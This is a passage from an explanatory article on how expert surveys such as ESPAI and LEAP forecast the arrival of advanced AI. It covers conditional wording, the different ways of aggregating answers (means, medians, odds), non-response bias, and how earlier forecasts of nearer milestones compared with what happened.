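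An arrival condition also partly implies a world condition. LEAP's announcement mentions no assumption about science continuing undisturbed, so panelists should have allowed for wars and slowdowns in their 80%. When they then assume that AGI arrives before 2100, they are mostly considering worlds in which nothing stopped it. The year 2050 therefore leaves out many of the disruptions that ESPAI's respondents are instructed to ignore. Unlike ESPAI, LEAP also reports a probability for the omitted worlds, the remaining 20%, although it doesn't separate disaster from technical failure.

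For the same reason, ESPAI's 2047 and LEAP's 2050 do not show that the two surveys nearly agree. Even if their definitions matched, removing the world conditions would move LEAP's date to about 2057 for a person with the median answers, and ESPAI's by an unknown amount. The FAOL forecast has no world condition.

### Does a deliberate slowdown count as a disruption?

AI companies paused some of their own training runs in 2026, so a respondent can no longer treat a deliberate slowdown as a remote possibility. It is unclear whether the condition excludes one. A pause of a few weeks at one company is hardly "major". A treaty that stopped the training of larger models for ten years would be major, but its supporters wouldn't call it "negative". Most human scientific activity would also carry on as before, but the treaty would hold back the research that the question is about.

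Two people with identical beliefs can therefore give different dates. Suppose that both answer a survey in 2025 and think that, without a slowdown, the probability of HLMI will rise from zero by two percentage points a year and reach 50% in 2050. Both also see a 40% chance of a treaty that would delay HLMI by ten years. The one who regards a treaty as a disruption ignores it and answers 2050. The other includes it. By 2054, her probability is 58% without the treaty and 38% with it, and 0.6 × 58% + 0.4 × 38% comes to 50%, so she answers 2054. The survey would record a four-year disagreement that comes only from how they read the condition.

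Some forecasters now state this condition explicitly. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. By November they had changed their minds, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They define its arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI.

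This milestone is much narrower than HLMI, and the forecasters are a small group rather than a survey sample, so the date can't be compared with ESPAI's. But the condition works the same way. Someone might give this milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down. She also sees a 25% chance of a substantial slowdown before then, which would cut the probability to 10%. Her overall probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%. She can therefore say that the milestone will likely arrive by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and also that it probably won't arrive by then.

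The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagrees with the group and puts the chance for 2027 not far below 50%. If "we do nothing to slow down", he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028. He also expects timelines to lengthen if companies or governments limit the pace of development. He attaches the no-slowdown condition to 2028 but not to 2027, so readers can't tell how much of the disagreement is about the technology and how much is about the odds of a slowdown, and the imaginary forecaster with 60% and 47.5% could agree with both sides.

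## How do means and medians treat low answers?

A few very low answers can leave a group's forecast almost unchanged or determine it completely, depending on how the organisers combine the answers. In ESPAI's 2023 round, among the people who named years for FAOL, the median time until even odds was 70 years. Adamczewski also lists the mean of the same answers, which is about 784,000 years.

### Four figures that can pass for "the expert estimate"

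The year in which "experts" give advanced AI an even chance may be any of the following:

- *Mean of the 50% years*: add up everyone's 50% year and divide by the number of people.
- *Median of the 50% years*: put everyone's 50% year in order and take the middle one.
- *50% year of the mean curve*: average everyone's probability for each year, then find the first year in which the average reaches 50%.
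- *50% year of the median curve*: take the middle probability for each year, then find the first year in which it reaches 50%.

Müller and Bostrom published a mean of 2081 and a median of 2040. ESPAI's dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL come from the mean curve. Adamczewski prefers the median curve.

Some papers use the word "median" for a year read off a mean curve. Sarma and colleagues call ESPAI's 2047 a "median estimate", although it is the year when the mean curve reaches 50%. The confusion goes back to the 2016 round, when Grace and colleagues charted "median estimates" that they had calculated from mean curves. Statisticians do call the 50% point of any such curve its median, but a reader will probably think that half of the experts named an earlier year and half a later one, which a mean curve doesn't guarantee.

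### Why two of the four are the same year

When the number of respondents is odd, the median of their 50% years and the 50% year of the median curve always agree. This holds even if some respondents have no 50% year, as long as they are ranked last.

1. The median probability for year t is at least 50% exactly when at least m + 1 people give t a probability of 50% or more.
2. A cumulative curve never falls, so a person gives t at least 50% exactly when her 50% year exists and is no later than t.
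3. The median probability for t is therefore at least 50% exactly when at least m + 1 people have a 50% year no later than t. That is the same as saying that the middle 50% year is no later than t.

The first year that satisfies this condition is both the median of the 50% years and the 50% year of the median curve. If fewer than m + 1 people have a 50% year, no year satisfies the condition, so neither figure exists. The same is true for 20%, 80% or any other level.

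This agreement is Adamczewski's only reason for choosing the median. He thinks it is probably a theorem but hasn't found a proof, and he asks readers to send him a proof or a counterexample. The steps above prove it for an odd number of experts. It can fail for an even number, because the median is then usually calculated by averaging the two middle values. Suppose one expert's probability rises evenly from zero in 2030 to 100% in 2050, and another's does the same between 2070 and 2090. Their 50% years are 2040 and 2080, so the median is 2060. But the average of their probabilities reaches 50% in 2050, when the first expert's is 100% and the second's is still zero.

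With hundreds of respondents, the two middle values are usually close together, so the difference rarely matters. Analysts can also remove it by always using the later of the two middle years and the lower of the two middle probabilities.

### Why the mean of the years fails

Grace and colleagues counted "never" as 100 million years. Three such answers among the roughly 387 people who were asked for years would add about 775,000 years to the FAOL mean, accounting for nearly all of it. Two such answers would produce roughly the mean for a 10% chance (about 508,000 years), and four would produce roughly the mean for a 90% chance (about 1.01 million years).

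So about 1% of respondents determine the result, and its size depends on a number none of them gave. Grace and colleagues say their own analysis was insensitive to the value they chose. That is plausible for a mean curve, because a person whose 50% year is a million years away and one whose 50% year is 100 million years away can both have a probability near zero throughout the next few centuries.

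A single very late answer can make the mean extreme, even if nobody says "never". Zhang and colleagues asked 20 people when there would be a 90% chance of AI routinely proving theorems that leading mathematics journals would publish. One person answered 60,000 years. The median was 45 years and the mean was 3,067, but without that person the mean would have been about 70.

Such answers can also create or hide trends. Among the 27 people who named years for HLMI in both 2016 and 2019, the mean time until a 50% chance fell by more than three centuries, from 453 years to 125, while the median fell only from 47 to 40.

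Answers can't be earlier than the present but can be arbitrarily late, which distorts the mean. A *trimmed mean* reduces this distortion by leaving out a fixed share of the earliest and latest answers. Grace and colleagues used trimmed means to test whether people who named years had changed their views since 2022, and found that the 50% year had moved about 12 years earlier for HLMI and 38 years earlier for FAOL. This method works as long as the share of "never" answers is smaller than the share trimmed from the late end. Otherwise, some "never" answers remain and the mean is again meaningless.

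### Ten experts, some of whom say "never"

Suppose six of ten experts think the probability that advanced AI has arrived will rise evenly from zero in 2030 to 100% in 2060. The other four are sure it will never arrive. The table shows what each method gives for this group and for a second group, in which four experts hold the first view and six hold the second.

| Figure | Six sure, four "never" | Four sure, six "never" |
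|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 50% years | None | None |
| Median of the 50% years | 2045 | None |
| Mean curve from 2060 onwards | 60% | 40% |
| 50% year of the mean curve | 2055 | None |
| Median curve from 2060 onwards | 100% | 0% |
| 50% year of the median curve | 2045 | None |

In the first group, the mean curve stops at 60% because four people always give a probability of zero. It reaches 50% only in 2055, when the six confident experts are at 83%, ten years after each of them reaches 50%. The median curve is the same as the curve of the six, as if the other four hadn't taken part.

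If two people in the first group change their minds, it becomes the second group. The mean curve's final level then falls by 20 percentage points, while the median curve's falls from 100% to 0%. With five people on each side, the median for 2060 is 50% only because the convention is to average the two middle values, 0% and 100%.

The median curve also doesn't depend on how strongly the minority doubts. If the four who say "never" instead gave an eventual probability of 30%, like the doubter in the earlier example, the mean curve would end at 72%, but the median curve would still end at 100%.

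Each curve has a 50% year under a different condition. The median curve has one when more than half of the respondents do. The mean curve has one when the average eventual probability is above 50%. Either condition can hold without the other:

| Eventual probabilities of ten experts | Mean curve ends at | Median curve ends at | Which has a 50% year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six at 60%, four at 0% | 36% | 60% | Only the median curve |
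| Six at 40%, four at 100% | 64% | 40% | Only the mean curve |

Most of the experts in the first row think that advanced AI will probably arrive, and most in the second think that it probably won't. The median curve therefore shows what a majority believes. The mean curve gives the probability that an outsider should assign if she will believe one of the experts but doesn't know which, and she should take the four certain doubters into account.

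### What happens in the real data

Low answers also separate the mean and median curves when hardly anyone says "never". For dates in the near future, most people give small probabilities and a few give large ones. The large ones raise the mean above the median, and no answer can go below zero to offset them. Zhang and colleagues recontacted 22 people who had been asked for probabilities. In 2016, these people had given HLMI a mean chance of 42% within 40 years and a median of 22%. In 2019, the mean was 25% and the median 10%.

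For distant dates, the mean is lower than the median, because most of the fitted curves are close to 100% and the few that are still low pull the mean down. The median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it, so it is steeper and makes the group look more confident. Adamczewski found this crossover for HLMI, FAOL and all four named occupations he examined.

For FAOL, he found that the individual probabilities for 2080 and 2100 formed a large cluster near zero and another near 100%. This is close to the ten-person example, and a median is least stable in such cases because a few people can move it across the gap between the clusters. However, the fixed-years form did not ask about dates that late, so for those who gave probabilities, the clusters are partly a product of the fitted curves.

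### Should analysts average probabilities or years?

In Adamczewski's terms, *vertical* aggregation combines everyone's probabilities for the same year, and *horizontal* aggregation combines the years in which each person's forecast reaches the same probability. Statisticians call those years *quantiles*, so the choice is between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles.

This can matter a lot, as in the counterexample, where one expert expects the event between 2030 and 2050 and the other expects it between 2070 and 2090.

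| Method | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 2034 | 2050 | 2086 |
| Average the years | 2052 | 2060 | 2068 |

Averaging the years gives a curve that rises between 2050 and 2070, the period in which neither expert thinks the event can happen. Averaging the probabilities keeps both views, so the curve is flat during those twenty years. The mean date is 2060 either way. In general, the two methods give the same mean date if every expert has one, but averaging the years never gives a wider spread and usually gives a narrower one, because it preserves each expert's uncertainty but removes their disagreement about when the event will happen.

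Whether the narrower forecast is better depends on why the experts disagree. If each of them knows something that the others don't, the group as a whole may deserve more confidence than its average member. If they are all overconfident, their disagreement is a sign of uncertainty that the forecast should reflect, and averaging the probabilities preserves it. Zhang and colleagues, citing 2014 work by Baron and others, note that averaging probabilities tends to pull the result towards the middle of the scale. Someone who ought to say 95% can err upwards by at most five points but downwards by much more, so random errors make the average too cautious.

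Years can't be averaged if one expert answers "never." If a third expert says the event will never happen, the average probability ends at 67%, but "never" can't be added to 2040 and 2080. Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean, which multiplies the years instead of adding them and so gives large values less influence, but he found that it had numerical and conceptual problems too. The median was the only way of combining years that he could apply. For the three experts it is 2080, the year when the median probability also reaches 50%.

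### The median-parameters method

Zhang and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, then combined the curves with the *median-parameters method*. They took the median of the shape parameters k and the median of the scale parameters θ, and drew the gamma curve with those two values.

They had planned to use the mean curve, but switched because work by Tidwell, and by Tidwell, Wallsten and Moore, had found that the new method gave more accurate forecasts. They add that the new method is simpler to compute, less sensitive to outliers and less prone to being pulled towards the middle. They also ran the planned analysis as a check. The 50% year for the 2019 answers was about 2060 by either method, but the new method gave a steeper curve.

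The effect is easier to see in the 2016 answers, for which both teams have published figures. Grace and colleagues' mean curve reached 10% in 2025 and 50% in 2061. In Zhang and colleagues' reanalysis, the years were 2032 and 2058, so readers who looked only at the 50% year would miss most of the difference.

A curve made from two separate medians need not resemble anyone's beliefs, and its 50% year need not be the median of the 50% years. Three invented experts show why:

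| Expert | Shape k | Scale θ | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 37 |
| B | 1 | 100 | 69 |
| C | 2 | 200 | 336 |
| Medians taken separately | 2 | 100 | 168 |

The middle expert's curve reaches 50% after 69 years, but the combined curve, which takes its shape from C and its scale from B, reaches 50% only after 168 years. These numbers are extreme, and the real results were close to those from the mean curve. Still, the proof that the two medians agree doesn't apply to this method.

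Low answers have limited influence in this method. An expert who gives a zero probability at every date may get an enormous scale, but it counts only as one value above the middle. But the result is always a gamma curve, so it would have a 50% year even if nine of the ten experts said "never", although that year might be millions of years away.

The evidence of accuracy that Zhang and colleagues cite can't settle how to treat doubters, because researchers can score a forecast only once they know what happened, and they can't confirm that something will never happen.

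### The geometric mean of odds

The methods so far hardly distinguish between a low answer and an extremely low one. Adamczewski illustrates this with two pairs of forecasts. If one expert says 1% and the other says 10%, the mean is 5.5%. If the first expert's answer is ten times lower, at 0.1%, the mean only falls to 5.05%.

A common recommendation is to combine *odds* instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, o = p ÷ (1 − p), so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The *geometric mean* of n people's odds is:

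o(group) = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

For answers of 1% and 10%, the odds are 1/99 and 1/9. The square root of their product is about 0.0335, which is a probability of 3.2%. If the sceptic lowers their answer from 1% to 0.1%, the group's forecast falls to 1.0%, less than a third of what it was.

This makes sense if the sceptic has evidence that justifies 0.1%, but it is a bad idea if people write very small numbers carelessly. Adamczewski warns that the most extreme forecasts may be overconfident.

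The method also fails on the ESPAI data because many respondents typed 0% or 100%. A probability of 0% means odds of zero, and multiplying by zero makes the group's forecast 0% whatever the other respondents answered. A probability of 100% means infinite odds, so one such answer makes the forecast 100%. If both are present, as in the ten-person example, the result is undefined. The fitted curves have the same problem, since for nearly every year many of them are too close to 0% or 100% for a computer to tell the difference. Computers also store tiny probabilities more precisely than probabilities just below 100%, so they can distinguish 10⁻¹⁸ from zero but round 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ up to 1. This gives very confident forecasts more influence than equally extreme sceptical ones.

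Analysts can avoid the zeros by *winsorising*, which means replacing all values beyond some limit with the limit itself. But they have to choose the limit, and the result depends heavily on it. For the ten experts in 2060, it would be:

| Lowest and highest probability allowed | Six sure, four "never" | Four sure, six "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 61% | 39% |
| 1% and 99% | 71% | 29% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% | 80% | 20% |

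The first row is almost the same as the ordinary mean, which was 60% and 40%. Adamczewski found something similar in the ESPAI data, where the mean curve roughly matched the geometric mean of odds with limits of about 1 to 10. Using the mean curve in effect means treating every forecast below 10% or above 90% as too extreme to believe. He finds this odd for a survey that asks half its respondents when they would give probabilities of 10% and 90%. But he considers winsorising too subjective for a headline result, since the data give no basis for choosing a limit.

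### Adamczewski's combined forecast

Adamczewski's own forecast from the 2023 data differs from the published ones in three ways that affect the numbers. He merged the answers about HLMI with those about FAOL, used the median curve instead of the mean curve, and replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones, which made little difference. The first two rows of the table are his calculations with the earlier method, the third is a rough estimate of what merging would have done with the mean curve, and the last is his preferred result.

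| Questions and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean curve | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean curve | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, mean curve (estimate) | About 2037 | 2070s | After 2110 |
| Both merged, median curve | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His figure of 2110 for FAOL is six years earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published. He wrote new code for the whole analysis, which may explain the difference.

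Almost all of the table's shift in the HLMI forecast from 2047 to 2073 comes from merging the two questions, rather than from using the median. Adamczewski mentions in a footnote that when the questions are kept apart, his methods give 50% years very similar to the earlier ones. The estimate in the third row supports this. He gave the questions equal weight, so a merged mean curve would lie halfway between the two separate ones. Drawing straight lines between the published points puts its 50% year at about 2080. The real curves rise fastest at the beginning of each interval, so the true date would be somewhat earlier and close to his 2073.

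Taking the median mainly changes the ends of the curve. It makes the 20% year about a decade later than merging alone would, because a minority who give high probabilities greatly raise the mean for early dates. It also makes the 80% year earlier. Merging can't have done that, because both mean curves are still below 80% in 2103, so their average is too. By 2103, the people who give low probabilities hold down the mean but are too few to hold down the median.

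Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and calls the mean of the probabilities a reasonable option. He has "moderate" confidence in merging. He thinks both choices have a large effect, so his forecast shouldn't be treated as a correction of the earlier ones.

### Is it right to merge tasks and occupations?

Adamczewski argues for merging mostly because of how people use the results. In his view, readers will remember one number whatever the organisers do, and if there are two, they can pick the one that suits them. He found that articles citing the survey overwhelmingly pick HLMI. He also points out that the earlier papers had already merged answers to the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms, despite the large differences between them. An objection in principle to combining answers that depend on wording would apply there too.

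A weakness of the comparison is that HLMI and FAOL have different definitions, whereas the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms share a definition and elicit points on the same curve. Grace and colleagues describe the relationship between tasks and occupations as debatable. If respondents think of HLMI and FAOL as different events, 2073 is not a forecast of either.

Only the HLMI respondents set aside major disruptions to science, so the merged forecast also mixes conditional and unconditional answers in equal parts. Readers cannot remove the condition from it, even with an estimate of how likely a disruption is.

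The merged mean curve also depends on how the two questions are weighted. More than twice as many people answered about HLMI as about FAOL, and Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give the questions equal weight. Counting every answer once would have given HLMI about 69% of the weight. On the same straight-line estimate, the curve would then reach 50% in the late 2060s instead of around 2080. Neither choice is obviously right, because the number of people asked each question reflects the organisers' priorities, not how likely each wording is to produce a good forecast.

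A merged median can also fall between the two groups. It reaches 50% when the shares of HLMI and FAOL respondents giving at least even odds add up to 100%, for example 65% and 35%. The middle respondent then reaches even odds later than most people asked about tasks and earlier than most people asked about occupations.

AI Impacts planned to use Adamczewski's code for later rounds, but the results Portfolio reported from the 2024 round were still two separate dates.

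### Two dates instead of one

Adamczewski's advice on reporting applies with or without merging. He asks people to give two points on the curve rather than only the year of a 50% chance. His short version is that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. If there is room, he adds the range of opinion for both dates. The middle half of the experts gave between 1% and 60% for 2048, and between 25% and 100% for 2103.

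Readers are less likely to mistake two dates for a prediction that something will happen in a particular year. Two dates also show differences that the 50% year alone doesn't show, such as those between the mean and median curves. But his longer version attributes both probabilities to "the median expert", which he acknowledges is a simplification because no expert was asked about 2048 or 2103. The 20% and the 80% may also come from different people, as with LEAP's two medians. A more accurate wording would be that at least half of the experts give at least a 20% chance by 2048, and at least half give at least an 80% chance by 2103.

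The second date also depends on how the analyst extends low answers. Among people who gave probabilities in 2023, at least half of those asked about HLMI and at least 85% of those asked about FAOL were below 80% at the last date asked (2063 or 2073). These low answers make up about a third or more of the merged answers if the two question forms have equal weight. These people's probabilities for 2103 come from fitted curves, because they weren't asked about any date that late. If all of their probabilities levelled off below 80%, the median would not reach 80% until roughly three-quarters of the remaining experts had.

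## What does the experts' median year tell us about when AI will arrive?

The median year marks the middle of expert opinion, but many experts' views are far from it. In Adamczewski's combined forecast, the middle half of the experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

Experts also disagree about less ambitious milestones. When respondents estimated the chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the middle half of the answers ranged from 30% to 90%.

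### Uncertainty, disagreement and sampling error

A range of years around a forecast can describe how unsure one person is, how much people disagree, or how precisely a survey has measured their average.

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* illustrates one person's uncertainty about when AI will arrive. The blogger sees a 25% chance that AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He leaves a quarter of the probability for after 2045 partly because he may be "fundamentally wrong about everything".

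People who are each very unsure can still agree on a middle year. In February 2026, leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety answered a survey for the Summit on Existential Security. Of the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, about half put the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving between 2032 and 2037. Each person's own range of plausible years could still be wider than that. A month earlier, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195.

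The ESPAI respondents who named years in 2023 make it possible to compare the two kinds of spread:

| Milestone | Typical person's uncertainty (median answers for 10% and 90%) | Disagreement (middle 70% of the answers for 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5 to 50 years away | 7 to 50 years away |
| FAOL | 40 to 100 years away | 20 to 200 years away |

The comparison is rough because the median answers for 10% and 90% may come from different people. Still, the experts' disagreement about HLMI was about as large as a typical expert's own uncertainty. They disagreed more about FAOL.

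LEAP's overall split is similar, with Murphy and colleagues attributing about half of the variation to each source. If one forecast has to represent the whole panel, the two add up:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

When the two parts are equal, the total standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, times that of either part alone. A chart that shows only how the experts' central forecasts differ therefore leaves out much of the uncertainty.

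*Sampling error* is how far an average would typically move if the organisers drew another sample of the same size from the same population. Grace and colleagues report a narrower confidence interval around the 2023 forecasts than around those from 2022, but warn that this is because of the larger sample, not a convergence of views. The standard error of an average is s ÷ √n, where s is the standard deviation of the answers and n is the number of people. If s is 35 percentage points, the standard error is 1.75 points with 400 people and about 0.9 with 1,600. The people in the larger sample still disagree as much, and their average can be just as wrong about AI.

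### Who answers the surveys?

A larger sample also doesn't help if the people who respond differ from those who don't. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 15% of those invited took part. For the 2024 round, Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, or 10%. The organisers then removed 472 people they had invited by mistake.

In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), which announced the 2023 results, a reader called lilly worried that researchers who are unconcerned about AI's risks may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. The same could be true of researchers who doubt that HLMI will arrive.

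It wouldn't take much. In 2023, the people who gave probabilities put the chance of HLMI within 40 years at 54.6% on average. Suppose that the 85% who didn't respond would have averaged 49%. The average for everyone invited would then be:

0.15 × 54.6% + 0.85 × 49% ≈ 49.8%

A gap of less than six percentage points between the two groups would therefore put the average below even odds.

AI Impacts has some evidence against a large bias towards early dates. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, the organisers paid respondents, and about 95% of people who answered any question finished the survey. The organisers also looked up the backgrounds of many non-respondents. People who took their first degree in Asia were 16% less likely than average to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI sooner, so correcting for this would make the date earlier. The most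 reassuring finding is that the median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster was the same among people who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI, but this doesn't show whether the dates would also stay the same.

According to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 round also think they reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the conferences where ESPAI finds its respondents. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found the academics more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers. Twenty-five interviews can't show how large the difference is across the field, and someone can doubt explosive growth and still expect HLMI soon. But if company researchers do expect HLMI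 sooner, having too few of them in the survey makes ESPAI's date later.

Two surveys from around the start of 2025 suggest how much the choice of respondents can matter, because both used ESPAI's definition of HLMI. ESPAI surveyed conference authors, who gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. The AI Digest surveyed 421 forecasters, recruited mainly through X and its own newsletter, and Epoch AI reports that half of them expected HLMI by 2030.

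The organisers' methods may explain some of the twelve-year difference, but the respondents were also very different. Among the AI Digest's forecasters, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. People who see this much risk have more reason than others to follow a newsletter about AI and fill in its survey.

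| Respondents | When they answered | How they came to take part | Milestone | Central answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI's conference authors | December 2024 | Invitation to all authors the organisers could reach; 10% replied | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Digest forecasters | Around the start of 2025 | Open survey, mainly through X and a newsletter | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2030 |
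| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Survey for a summit; 59 agreed to publication | AGI, with a lower standard than "every task" | About half between 2032 and 2037 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Standing panel | AGI, as judged by the panel | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Cybernews researchers | October 2026 | Online poll of 103 people | As good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | Three to five years away |

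The Cybernews entry comes from adding up the shares that Playtech reports. 22.3% said AGI already exists and 24.3% expected it within two years, which together is just under half. Another 19.4% chose three to five years, which takes the total past half.

The AI safety leaders differ from ESPAI's respondents in two ways. The leaders answered about an easier milestone, and many of them presumably chose their work because they thought powerful AI might come soon. The dates alone can't show how much each difference contributes to the gap between the two groups' forecasts. Because of the second difference, a reader also can't treat the leaders as a random sample of people who know the subject well.

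### Why did ESPAI's date move from 2060 to 2042?

ESPAI's 50% year for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, moving from 2061 to 2060. It then fell to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Counted from each survey, these forecasts put HLMI 45, 37, 24 and 18 years away. The latest answers date from December 2024, so they don't reflect anything that has happened in AI since.

Random sampling variation is a poor explanation for the largest drop. Grace and colleagues compared trimmed means and found a statistically significant difference for both HLMI (p = 0.0001) and FAOL (p = 0.0052).

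Over that period, the 50% year moved 48 years earlier for FAOL and 13 years earlier for HLMI. The time until FAOL fell from 142 years to 93, and the time until HLMI fell from 37 to 24, so each became about 35% shorter. The same proportional change moves a more distant date by more years, so the larger shift for FAOL doesn't show that experts changed their minds more about occupations than about tasks. Forecasts for 32 narrower tasks, most of them expected much sooner, moved earlier by an average of only one year.

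ESPAI's rounds can't directly show that individuals changed their minds, because each round has a different set of respondents. Zhang and colleagues asked the same 49 people twice, and the group's 50% year for HLMI moved later, from 2062 in 2016 to 2076 in 2019. The shift came from the 22 who gave probabilities; the 27 who named years showed no detectable change. Most of the 22 already gave HLMI less than a 50% chance by the last date they were asked about, so fitting curves to their answers turned a fall in low probabilities into a much later 50% year.

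So few people can't tell us much about the whole field, but the result is a warning against treating a stable group date as stable opinion. A group's date can also move when nobody changes their mind. Suppose that these are the shares of two groups whose 50% years fall by a given date:

| Group | By 2045 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Company researchers | 60% | 80% |
| Academics | 20% | 40% |

If a quarter of the respondents work for companies, the share of the whole sample whose 50% year is 2060 or earlier is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%, so the median is 2060. If three-quarters work for companies, the share whose 50% year is 2045 or earlier is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%, so the median is 2045. The organisers would report that the median had fallen by 15 years, although no researcher had changed their forecast.

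Doubters can have a similar effect by not responding. If six experts give 50% years of 2035, 2040, 2045, 2050, 2060 and 2080, and three doubters have no such year and are ranked last, the median is 2060. If two of the doubters ignore the next survey, the median of the remaining seven answers is 2050. A journalist comparing the two surveys would think experts now expect AI ten years sooner.

Some evidence suggests this isn't what happened in 2023. The newly added conferences made little difference to the answers, and the release of ChatGPT since the previous round gave people a reason to reconsider. The evidence for 2024 is thinner. The response rate dropped from 15% to 10%, and it isn't clear whether the people who stopped responding were more sceptical than the rest. If the survey missed more company researchers than before, that may have hidden part of a real shift towards earlier dates.

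LEAP can avoid this problem by comparing the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists in 2025, and again nine months later, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, but 15% of all participants went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. The other 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. This question is about AI's impact rather than its arrival, but LEAP could follow its panelists' AGI forecasts in the same way.

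### How did forecasts of nearer milestones turn out?

Nobody can check a forecast of HLMI yet, so any evidence of accuracy has to come from forecasts of nearer milestones. AI Impacts itself sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

In later rounds of ESPAI, the forecast date for a task can move later even if the original forecast was right. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016, which could suggest that the experts of 2016 were too optimistic. But the organisers kept every old task on the list, whether or not they thought AI had already mastered it, and still asked how many years it would take. For example, AI mastered poker in 2019, the median date from people who named years in 2016. A respondent who answered "zero years" in 2022 would still have given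 a later date.

By 2026, only the ten-year forecasts among the fixed-years forecasts from 2016 had reached their target date. Researchers can now score them alongside the forecasts from people who named years. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the average of the squared differences between each forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. People gave AI a 70% chance of winning at poker within ten years, and it did, so that forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. The missed 90% forecast for Angry Birds scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. That one confident miss adds as much to the total as nine forecasts like the one about poker, so a score for the 2016 experts will depend heavily on a few such misses.

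More complete results exist for the AI Digest's survey. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened:

| Measure | Level when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
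| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

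These people expected HLMI very soon. LEAP's experts, who gave later dates, have done worse on the few questions with early results. In November and December 2025, their median forecast for the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached the 33% forecast for 2030 soon after the survey closed.

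A reader's comment under the post makes the miss look smaller. The test set had only 15 problems, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. Before GPT-5.2, models had together solved three of the problems, although none had solved more than one. The experts clearly guessed too low, but a difference of three problems is too small to show how much faster AI is progressing than they think.

LEAP's questions about METR's *time horizon* have a similar record. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. In spring 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was 18 minutes short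 of the median forecast with more than seven months left in the year, so the forecast will probably turn out too low.

The same experts gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes about 1.2 doublings, so the two medians imply that a typical expert expected the horizon to double roughly once every three years from the end of 2026, although a single new model had just doubled the record. Superforecasters named 2028 for the same milestone.

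### Should readers move the medians earlier?

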